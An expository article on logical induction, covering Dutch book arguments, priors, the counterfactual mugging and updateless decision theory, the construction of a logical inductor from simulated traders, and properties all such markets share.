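# Logical induction and the dependence of decisions on a prior

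## Priors, logical facts and choosing in advance

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor keeps revising its probabilities as it computes, and no efficiently computable strategy for betting against those probabilities can make unlimited money at limited risk.

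Logical induction bears on a dispute in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. Some decision theorists hold that an agent should act as it would have chosen to act before it learned a certain fact. To do this, the agent needs a set of earlier probabilities to return to. These are easy to identify for a coin toss but much harder for a mathematical fact, because the fact could never have turned out differently and the agent may have changed its mind about it many times just by thinking.

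### Probability, prior and expected utility

Probability here means degree of belief, which is traditionally measured through betting. Someone whose probability for A is 0.2 should be willing to pay up to $20 for a ticket that returns $100 if A is true and nothing otherwise. Someone whose probabilities are inconsistent can then be led into a certain loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who assigns A a probability of 0.75 and not-A a probability of 0.30. This person will pay $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A. The pair costs $105 and returns exactly $100 whether or not A is true. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and the possibility of one is the best-known argument for the basic rules of probability, which are that no possibility gets a negative number and that the numbers for all the possibilities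 sum to 1.

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before taking some stated information into account, so what counts as the prior depends on the information. My probabilities at noon are my prior for whatever I learn at one o'clock, even though they already reflect everything I learned in the morning.

Conditioning is the standard rule for moving on from a prior. On learning E, and nothing else, the agent adopts for every A the new probability

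P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E).

This means setting the probability of every possibility that E rules out to zero and scaling up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again.

Expected utility connects belief to choice. Give each outcome a number, its utility, for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each one weighted by its probability, and the theory tells the agent to pick an act for which this average is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the idea with a walker who would rather not carry an umbrella on a sunny day but would rather meet rain with it than without it. Here is that walker's prior, with invented numbers:

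| | Rain later | Dry later |
|---|---|---|
| Dark clouds in the morning | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Clear sky in the morning | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Suppose a dry walk is worth 10 without an umbrella and 8 with one, and a wet walk is worth 0 without an umbrella and 6 with one. Before looking out of the window, the walker assigns probability 0.15 to rain with dark clouds and 0.05 to rain without them, so the probability of rain is 0.2. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and taking it has 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6, so leaving it is better. Then the walker sees dark clouds, which had a probability of 0.25. Conditioning on them raises the probability of rain to 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and taking it has 6.8, so taking it is better.

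None of these rules specifies where the prior should come from. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, most people expect the next raven to be black, but with some coherent priors, conditioning on those observations leaves that expectation unchanged or even lowers it. Subjective Bayesians accept this and permit any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, for instance that an agent should spread its probability evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to. The disagreement is old and unresolved, and it arises even for ordinary facts about ravens.

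### Uncertainty about what follows

Garrabrant and colleagues point out that even if you know what algorithm a computer is running, you can be unsure of its output in two different ways. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to look at the coin, because thinking won't tell you how it landed. They call this empirical uncertainty. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and you have never worked that out, you could find the answer by calculation alone. They call this logical uncertainty.

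Logical uncertainty is common, and people routinely reason about it with numbers. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) asks for the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people will give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. A mathematician asked whether a very large number N is prime can reasonably start with a probability of 1/ln N before trying any divisors.

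Standard probability theory does not allow these probabilities. If A implies B, then P(A) can be at most P(B), because B is true in every possibility in which A is. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even", since a truth of arithmetic follows from anything, so an agent that follows the rules must be at least as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is odd, the probability of "even" must be 0 by the same argument. A probability of one half is wrong either way, and the agent must assign the right probability before doing any calculation. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

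The restriction still allows some uncertainty about mathematics. Yuan explains that someone with coherent probabilities must give probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms they accept, but can remain uncertain about statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and can condition on those statements when they come to accept them. Someone who believes the usual axioms of arithmetic can learn in this way that the axioms are consistent. They cannot be uncertain about the digits of pi, because a finite calculation settles each one.

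Conditioning does no better than the static rules. If E is a theorem, then P(E) = 1 already, and dividing by 1 changes nothing. Yet people do learn from theorems. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails an oddity in the orbit of Mercury that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He became more confident in his theory, and rightly, though he had made no new observation. He had learned a logical fact, and the standard rule has no way to account for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the case under the name "the problem of old evidence".

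The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi could comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking takes this passage as his starting point. He and others proposed versions of a weaker rule, which requires P(A) ≤ P(B) only once the agent has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this rule doesn't specify what the probabilities should be before the proof is found, which is when a logically uncertain agent needs them.

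### The counterfactual mugging

The decision problem at the centre of the dispute comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, a predictor you know to be honest and reliable, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You had never heard of the arrangement before, you will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your decision.

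Looked at from where you stand, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Looked at from before the toss, the two ways of responding compare like this:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If you had known of the deal in advance, you could have committed yourself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you ever refuse Omega the $100. He then removes that option by having Omega appear only after the coin toss, so whether you pay depends entirely on how you reason now.

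Each row of the table is a policy, a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing it might observe. An agent chooses updatelessly if, after an observation, it still follows the policy that looked best beforehand. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first described a decision theory built on this idea, which soon became known as updateless decision theory. An updateless agent pays because "pay if asked" had the higher expected utility under its prior (taking dollars as utilities). An agent that conditions on tails before comparing the two acts expects −$100 from paying and $0 from refusing, so it refuses.

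In everyday problems the two ways of choosing agree. The walker with the umbrella has four policies, and the one with the highest expected utility by the prior, 8.7, is to take the umbrella when the clouds are dark and leave it when the sky is clear. The walker would do the same after looking out of the window and conditioning. The two methods agree because what the walker gets on a cloudy morning depends only on what the walker does on cloudy mornings, so each row of the table can be optimized separately. In Nesov's problem, what you receive on heads depends on what you would do on tails, so the rows can't be optimized separately. The best policy overall can therefore include an act that is the worst choice on the one branch where you perform it.

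It also matters that the agent compares whole policies instead of choosing its response to each observation separately. The LessWrong reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives a small example. Someone shows an agent the result of a coin toss and lets it choose between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on the other result. An agent that considers only its answer to heads, and expects that it would say $10 on tails, does best by saying $10. An agent that compares policies finds that choosing $20 on either result pays the most. Dai's first version of the theory chose responses one observation at a time, a defect he later corrected.

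Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it will bring about, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for. In the mugging, an agent following either of these older theories refuses to pay once the coin has landed tails. The same agent would have agreed to pay if someone had offered it a binding commitment early enough. For the causal theory, this means before Omega examined the agent in order to predict it, since only then could the commitment affect the prediction. LessWrong calls this dynamic inconsistency: the agent would pay to prevent itself from making a choice that it will later regard as correct.

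Whether that is a fault in the agent is debatable. A commenter under Nesov's post argues for paying by supposing that the toss had gone the other way, and Omega told you that you would now be $10,000 richer if it hadn't predicted your refusal. You would wish you were the sort of person who pays, and being that sort of person means paying when asked. The reply is that the toss has already happened and you know which world you are in. The $4,950 is an average over both worlds, so it won't persuade someone who doubts that the other world should still count.

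### Where the one half comes from

Both sides of that argument take the figure of 0.5 for granted. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, MBlume (2009) asked where it comes from, and replaced the coin with an urn that holds one marble. Omega looks into the urn and asks you for 1,000 units of utility if the marble is blue, or gives you 1,000 if it is red and you would have agreed to the request on blue. Because the stakes are equal, agreeing is worthwhile only if red is more likely than blue. But you have been studying this urn for years, and your probability has gone up and down. Other people have been running a prediction market on the colour, and Omega now shows you a chart of its prices. It is unclear which of these probabilities you should use. One commenter gave the usual answer, that you should use all the information you have. That can't be right for an updateless agent,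 because the information you have now includes Omega's report that the marble is blue. Such an agent has to set aside some of what it knows, and the instruction to choose "as before" does not specify how much.

The same difficulty had already arisen in the coin version. A commenter called Caspian imagined a rival to Omega, No-mega, who pays $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If p is the prior probability, before either appears, that the one you meet will be No-mega, then a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. Others in the thread objected that No-mega is irrelevant because you have in fact met Omega. They may be right, but an agent who argues this way has updated on Omega's arrival while declining to update on the coin toss, and it should explain why it treats the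 two differently.

With a coin or an urn, there is a definite series of earlier states to choose among, and in each the agent's probabilities obeyed the standard rules. If Omega instead uses the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, a logically omniscient agent was never uncertain of the answer. An ordinary reasoner was, but it could not have gone from uncertainty to knowledge by conditioning. Dai noticed this gap in 2009 and filled it with a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply the agent with beliefs about logical facts. Logical inductors are the most developed candidate for that role, but they have a different set of probabilities at every stage of their thinking. The claim that paying is the better choice therefore has to specify which probabilities it relies on, and it is an open question whether there is a fact about which ones count.

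## The logical induction criterion and an algorithm that meets it

Logical induction treats probabilities as betting prices, as the Dutch book argument does. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so an agent whose probability for the sentence is 0.3 will buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. The Dutch book argument requires that nobody be able to make a guaranteed profit from the agent, however much logic they know. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken this to a requirement that a computable agent can meet.

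### Sentences, proofs and possible worlds

The sentences belong to a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. This language can express Goldbach's conjecture, as well as claims about whether a given digit of pi is even or what a given program will output. A pricing is a computable function that assigns every sentence a rational number between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day, where the days are successive stages of a computation. P_n(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n.

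Garrabrant and colleagues picture a person filling in a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a new column every day. The spreadsheet separates what the person has already worked out from what they could work out with more time. Its entries don't have to obey the laws of probability. For example, the definition of a market allows it to price both φ and not-φ at 0.6 on the same day.

The market gets proofs from an outside source called a deductive process, which is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2 and so on, where each set contains all the earlier ones. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. You can think of the process as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

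A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is still possible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and treats "and", "or", "not" and "if" correctly. This test is very weak because it treats a statement like "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 3" as having no internal structure. There are therefore possible worlds in which that digit is both a 3 and a 7, until the deductive process outputs sentences that rule them out. The test has to be weak so that a limited reasoner can apply it. A finite calculation can check a finite list of sentences for this kind of consistency, but no algorithm can check in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with arithmetic.

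Once the blocks are numbered, the deductive process sends the market only messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false". Any other information about arithmetic in the market's prices has to come from the trading.

### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n lists the sentences to buy or sell and gives a formula for each that calculates the number of shares from the prices through day n. A negative number means selling.

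Take an order to buy three shares of φ and sell two shares of ψ on a day when φ costs 40 cents and ψ costs 30. The trader pays $1.20, receives 60 cents, and is 60 cents out of pocket. Its position is −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ, with each sentence counting as 1 if true and 0 if false:

| | ψ true | ψ false |
|---|---|---|
| φ true | +$0.40 | +$2.40 |
| φ false | −$2.60 | −$0.60 |

Like every trade, the position is worth zero at the prices on the day it is made. Traders profit only if the deductive process later rules out the worlds in which they lose.

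A trader can make money without knowing what a sentence means or whether it is true. One example trader in *Logical Induction* compares the prices of φ and not-not-φ, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 50 cents and not-not-φ costs 56, it buys 0.06 shares of φ and sells 0.06 shares of not-not-φ. It makes about a third of a cent because the two sentences have the same truth value in every possible world.

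Traders face two restrictions, efficiency and continuity. Efficiency means that the program that writes a trader's strategy for day n can run longer each day, but its running time must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. This polynomial limit was chosen for mathematical convenience. With linear-time traders, the same construction would produce a market that needs less computation but is less capable.

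Continuity means that a tiny change in prices can change a trader's orders only slightly. In effect, the trader reads prices with only finite precision. The formulas guarantee continuity because a trader may build them only from prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maxima, and a kind of division in which the divisor never falls below 1. Continuity matters because the market will set its prices based on the orders, which themselves depend on the prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. Such a sentence exists because arithmetic can describe the program that computes the prices. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit; otherwise, it is false and sellers profit. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would therefore place a profitable order at every price.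 A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling must place an order of zero at some price in between, and the market can choose that price.

### Exploiting a market

A trader's possible net worths on day n are the total values of its trades through that day, calculated in each world still possible on day n. The trader exploits the market if the set of its possible net worths over all days is bounded below but not above. In other words, a single limit on its debt holds on every day in every world possible on that day, but its possible wealth has no limit.

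Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process doesn't publish the theorem until day 100. By day 99 the trader has spent $49.50, and its shares are worth nothing in the possible worlds where the sentence is false. On day 100 the theorem rules out those worlds. The trader has now spent $50 on shares worth $100, and from then on its net worth rises by 50 cents a day in every remaining world. It never risked more than $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

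The lower bound rules out strategies that keep raising the stakes. A trader might buy 10 shares at a low price and sell them at a high one, then do the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. It profits from each round, but it risks a larger loss each time, so its possible debt has no limit and it does not exploit the market.

The definition is more generous to the trader on the upper side, where it requires unlimited wealth in possible worlds but doesn't require the trader ever to collect it. Suppose the price of φ sinks towards zero, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, spending no more than $1 in total. If φ is never refuted, then on every day there is a possible world in which φ is true and all of those shares pay. The trader therefore exploits the market, even if φ is never proved.

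A trader can also profit from sentences that will never be settled individually. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5, and once the process publishes "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering those prices.

A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

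The argument for this standard of good reasoning is that any efficient method for spotting a pattern in mathematics can also be used to make money from prices that ignore the pattern. A market that nobody can exploit must therefore end up reflecting every such pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues support the argument with a list of seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from reasoning about logical facts. They designed the criterion around two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten others follow.

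The criterion applies to the whole infinite history of prices, so a market can meet it even if a trader profits over some finite period. For example, a trader that makes a million dollars in the first year and nothing afterwards has not exploited the market.

### What changed from the Dutch book

Suppose an agent prices "the 87,653rd digit of pi is even" at 50 cents, and a bookie has computed the digit. The bookie can win 50 cents from the agent with one bet. In the classical setting this gain is certain, because the digit is the same in every logically consistent world. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that this makes the classical condition far too strong. A bookie who knows one logical fact the agent doesn't can always win, so only a logically omniscient agent is safe.

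The bookie is a legitimate trader under the new criterion, because a very fast program can have the parity of one digit written into it from the start. The bookie may buy shares every day at 50 cents and make a large profit once the proof arrives. The criterion allows that profit but protects the agent by keeping it finite. This requires only that the price rise quickly enough for the bookie's total gains to level off.

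Efficiency matters when there are infinitely many questions. No program can contain the parities of infinitely many digits, so a trader that bets on a new digit every day needs a way to predict them within its time limit. If there is no such way, the trader cannot exploit a price near one half for each new digit.

The classical test values every bet in the logically consistent worlds, while the new one values bets at each stage in the worlds that the deductive process has not yet excluded. The new test therefore counts a possible loss against a trader that is right about a theorem until the deductive process proves it, which holds the trader and the market to the same public knowledge.

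Garrabrant and colleagues describe their criterion as a weakening of the Dutch book condition. It is weaker overall but stricter in one respect. A Dutch book must make money in every consistent world, whereas a trader can exploit a market by making unlimited money in only some possible worlds, as long as its losses in the others are limited. An agent that assigned probability 0 to a statement the axioms leave open could satisfy the classical condition but would fail the new one, because a trader could exploit it by buying ever cheaper shares in that statement.

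Other researchers have relaxed the Dutch book condition by measuring how badly an agent violates it. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), which proposes a bounded version of the condition as a training objective for language models, traces this approach to work by Schervish and others in 2002 and 2003. They measured an agent's incoherence by how large a loss a bookie could force on it, on a normalized scale. Such a measure can grade a set of beliefs at a single moment, which the logical induction criterion cannot do.

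### Building the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable market that meets the criterion, and they give an algorithm that constructs it. The algorithm simulates the traders and sets each day's prices so that their combined orders that day can make almost no money.

The algorithm begins by listing the traders. No general test can determine whether a program always finishes in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial and enforces the time limit itself. To get a trader's strategy for day n, it runs the trader's program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program has produced a valid strategy by then, the algorithm uses it. Otherwise, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears in this list, and trader number k starts trading on day k.

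Next, the algorithm caps each trader's losses. For a trader with a budget of b dollars, it calculates each day how much the trader's order would lose in each possible world, and compares that loss with what the trader has left there, which is b plus its net worth so far. If the order would lose more than the trader has left in any world, the algorithm shrinks the whole order just enough that the trader can cover the loss in every world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $5 is already down $3 in some world and places an order that would lose another $8 there. It has $2 left, so the algorithm cuts the order to a quarter of its size. The trader is then out of money in that world, and the algorithm ignores it from the next day on.

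Any trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, so capping those losses at a large enough budget would not change its trades. The algorithm can't determine that budget in advance, so it runs a separate copy of every trader for every whole-number budget ($1, $2, $3 and so on).

It then combines all of these copies into a single trader. The copy of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader places that fraction of the copy's orders. Each copy can lose at most b dollars, and the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2, so the combined trader never loses more than $2. If any copy makes unlimited money, its fixed fraction of that money is also unlimited, and the other copies can offset at most $2 of it. The combined trader therefore exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does. There are infinitely many budgets, but each day's calculation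 is finite because only the first n traders are active on day n and all sufficiently large budgets lead to the same orders.

The last step is to find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. One rule for adjusting prices adds to each sentence's price the number of shares that the combined trader would order at the current prices, then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, but the rule turns any list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list, and it is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that the rule leaves at least one list of prices unchanged.

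At those prices, the combined trader buys shares of a sentence only if the price is already $1 and sells them only if it is already $0, since otherwise the rule would have moved the price. Buying at $1 can't make a profit because a share pays at most $1, and selling at $0 can't because the seller receives nothing and may have to pay out later. So the day's trade makes no profit in any world.

Brouwer's theorem only establishes that such prices exist, and they may not be rational numbers. The algorithm therefore searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in every world. The combined trader's total gain then stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the combined trader would too, so no efficient trader does.

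The algorithm uses the published theorems only to cap traders' losses. The search for prices ignores them and considers all worlds. Once the deductive process publishes φ, a trader that has been buying φ loses nothing on those shares in any remaining world, so its budget no longer limits it. Traders that keep selling φ lose money in every remaining world until they have none left, and the price of φ rises because they can no longer hold it down.

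This differs from Bayesian learning, despite a superficial resemblance. In Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, a predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its data, gives simpler ones more weight, and conditions on what it observes. Each hypothesis is a complete account of the data, whereas a trader can cover much less. It might encode only the rule that the prices of φ and not-φ should sum to 1, and correct the market whenever they don't. The algorithm also never divides P(A and E) by P(E), as Bayesian conditioning does.

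### A market in one sentence

A market with two traders and a single sentence φ, at price p, is small enough to work out by hand. Trader A orders 0.7 − p shares, so it buys when the price is below 70 cents and sells when it is above. Trader B orders 0.4 − p shares. Give A weight 1 and B weight 2. The combined order is

(0.7 − p) + 2 × (0.4 − p) = 1.5 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price A buys 0.2 shares, and B's order to sell 0.1 shares counts double, so the two cancel. Now swap the weights. The combined order becomes 2 × (0.7 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 1.8 − 3p, and the price is 0.6. The traders and the sentence are the same in both markets. Only the weights differ, and here they do some of the work that a prior does for a Bayesian.

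The example also shows why the algorithm has to search for its prices. With the original weights, the adjustment rule turns a price of p into 1.5 − 2p, so 0.5 is a fixed point. But applying the rule repeatedly from 0.6 gives 0.3, 0.9, 0 and 1, after which the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches 0.5.

Suppose the traders repeat their orders every day, each trader's losses (before weighting) are capped at $1, and the deductive process publishes φ on day 6. The price doesn't move that day, because neither trader's orders depend on proofs. But B is now losing 5 cents a day in every remaining world. By the end of day 20 it has lost its whole dollar, so on day 21 only A trades and the price rises to 0.7. If a third trader with weight 1 joins that day and orders 1 − p shares of anything the process has published, the price rises to 0.85 instead. A is then selling shares that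 are certain to pay $1, at a loss of 15 cents each. A has made $2 in profits on top of its original dollar, so it can cover these losses for more than four months before the price reaches 1.

In the real algorithm, the list includes every efficient strategy from the start, so it includes a trader that buys proven sentences. That trader may be far down the list, though, and so have little weight. For example, the copy of trader 10 with a budget of $5 has weight 2^(−15), or 1/32,768. If it earns a dollar a day, it adds one dollar to the combined trader's wealth every 32,768 days.

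### What the algorithm cannot do

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but "ultimately impractical". The search for prices alone would take too much computation. With just eleven possible prices for each of 100 sentences, the algorithm would have 11^100 combinations to try, and on most days it would need far finer prices. They don't give a definite running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. They suggest comparing the algorithm with Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run but which has still been useful as a theoretical ideal.

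The guarantees are also slow to take effect. They describe what happens eventually, and for some of them no algorithm can calculate how long that will take. Suppose a computable formula took any sentence and any margin, and gave a deadline by which the sentence's price would come within that margin of 1 and stay there if the sentence was provable. You could then find out whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking for missed deadlines at smaller and smaller margins. The search would eventually find a proof of any provable sentence, and an unprovable sentence would eventually miss a deadline, because a logical inductor's price for it settles below 1. But no algorithm can decide provability in a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic, so no such formula exists.

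One of the seventeen desired properties is unattainable for a different reason. The logician Haim Gaifman wanted a reasoner's confidence in a statement of the form "for every x, such-and-such holds" to approach certainty as it confirmed each example in turn. No computable procedure can do this and also have beliefs that become logically consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave up Gaifman's property and kept computability and consistency in the limit.

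A logical inductor also doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about. If you care about Goldbach's conjecture, you can't tell the algorithm to concentrate on it. Savage had asked for a theory that accounts for the time and effort thinking takes, and logical induction doesn't supply one. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes a later framework, the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, that adds decisions to the market by giving each decision problem to the highest-bidding trader. The paper treats both frameworks as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the economic idea that nobody can consistently beat the market.

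Some decisions also require an agent to ask what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. In 1993, a mathematician could sensibly say that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of an unexpected kind. Once the theorem has been proved, classical logic lets anything follow from its falsity. Before the proof, a logical inductor has to set prices that allow for both possibilities, and Garrabrant and colleagues think its conditional probabilities from that period are probably reasonable, though they haven't proved this. The version of the counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi requires this kind of reasoning, because the agent has to consider what would have happened if the digit had been different.

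Finally, the algorithm gives little insight into why a particular belief changed. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", and they leave open whether there is a more principled account of the individual steps. A Bayesian can explain a change of mind by pointing to the prior, the evidence and the rule that connects them, whereas the explanation for a logical inductor's move from 0.5 to 0.7 is that a great many simulated traders changed their orders.

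## What all logical inductors share and where two may differ

Listing the traders or the candidate prices in a different order may change the market the algorithm produces, but the new market still meets the criterion. Any property that follows from the criterion alone therefore holds for every logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove many such properties, mostly by supposing that a market lacks the property and then describing an efficient trader that would exploit that market.

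### Prices settle, and settle consistently

In every logical inductor, the price of each sentence converges to a limit. Suppose instead that the price of φ kept dropping below 40 cents and climbing above 60 forever. A trader could buy a share on every dip and sell it on every peak. To keep its orders continuous, it starts buying when the price falls below 45 cents and owns a whole share by the time the price reaches 40. It starts selling when the price rises above 55 and has sold the whole share by 60. Each round earns it at least 10 cents, and because it never owns more than one share, it never has more than 50 cents at risk. The trader would exploit the market, so no logical inductor's prices can behave this way.

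The limits also form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms, so theorems end at 1, refutable sentences end at 0, and the probability that either of two mutually exclusive sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. To see why the probabilities add, suppose the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, but the prices settle at 30 cents for φ, 40 for ψ and 60 for "φ or ψ". A trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. Once the deductive process has ruled out the worlds where both are true, the share of "φ or ψ" pays exactly what the trader owes on the other two. The trader keeps the 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day.

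None of this is guaranteed on any particular day. On day 17, a market might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1 and prove that the capped conditional prices form a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. You can therefore get an inductor for Peano arithmetic by starting with one that has no axioms and conditioning it on more of that theory's axioms each day.

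### Patterns before proofs

A simple program can get the right answer about theorems in the limit by pricing every sentence at 0 until a proof turns up and at 1 afterwards. But this program can't anticipate a proof.

Suppose a very slow computer program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the axioms can't prove this as a general statement. They can still prove it for each individual input, because a record of the program's run on that input is a proof. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". The proof of φ_n may not arrive until long after day n, and the delay may keep growing. In every logical inductor, the price of φ_n on day n still approaches 1 as n grows.

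The trader behind this result buys one share of the day's sentence when it costs less than 95 cents, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and then looks for another share to buy. It never risks more than a dollar. If the price were below 95 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would make at least 5 cents infinitely often. The argument works for any sequence of theorems that a fast program can write down, however hard the theorems are to prove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims that he began to believe new ones before checking them.

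The same kind of argument applies to relationships between sentences. On day n, the prices of "the program outputs 0 on input n" and the matching sentences for outputs 1 and 2 may each be far from the truth, but their sum approaches $1. If the axioms prove that exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about $3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

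### Digits that look random

Some sequences have no such pattern to find. The standard example is whether a digit of pi is a 7. A polynomial-time trader can calculate the nth digit by day n, so the formal version uses positions given by the Ackermann function, which grow far too quickly for the trader to calculate the digits in time. By n = 4, the position is a number too long to write out.

A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if no efficient method, even one that consults the market's prices, can pick out an infinite part of the sequence in which the long-run fraction of true sentences differs from p. If the sentences about 7s in the digits of pi are pseudorandom with frequency one tenth, then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents in every logical inductor. Nobody has proved that the digits of pi meet this condition.

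Suppose the price kept returning to 7 cents. A trader could buy at 7 cents, and since about a tenth of its shares would eventually pay a dollar, it would make about 3 cents a share on average. The answers may take a long time to arrive, so the trader never holds more than one unsettled share in total. If the price kept returning to 13 cents, a similar trader would sell. The price of each sentence still ends at 0 or 1 once the deductive process settles it.

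A market can be right in this sense and still have a terrible record. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block make the same claim, that some remote digit of pi is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price the sentences in each new block at 50 cents. But after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of the sentences it has priced at 50 cents have turned out true, and the next block, ten times as long, may reverse that. The fraction of true sentences never converges, so this sequence isn't pseudorandom by the definition above. A stronger version of the theorem covers it by considering only selections of sentences that are spread out enough for earlier answers to come in. By that test, the price on day n still approaches 50 cents.

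### Trust in later prices

A market's prices also include predictions about its own later prices. Suppose a ticket will pay whatever φ costs on some fixed later day. If φ costs 60 cents today and the ticket costs 70, a trader can buy φ and sell the ticket. On the later day, the trader sells φ for exactly what it owes on the ticket, so it keeps the 10 cents whatever φ then costs. Over any efficiently listed sequence of sentences, the gap between a sentence's price today and the market's current expectation of its later price therefore shrinks to zero.

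A related theorem is, roughly, that an inductor gives φ a probability of at least 95 percent on the supposition that φ's later price will be above 95 cents. The exact statement has to blur the threshold because some sentences are about their own prices. For example, if a sentence says that its price on that later day will be below 50 cents, an inductor should give it no credence on the supposition that the price will be 50 cents or more.

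Abram Demski, who has written about logical induction and its use in decision theory, points out that this trust extends only to the market as a mathematical object, not to what the computer running it prints tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation.

### What the first million days may look like

A theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call closure under finite perturbations shows how little these results imply about any given day. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, if you set every price on day 23 of a logical inductor to zero, it would still be a logical inductor.

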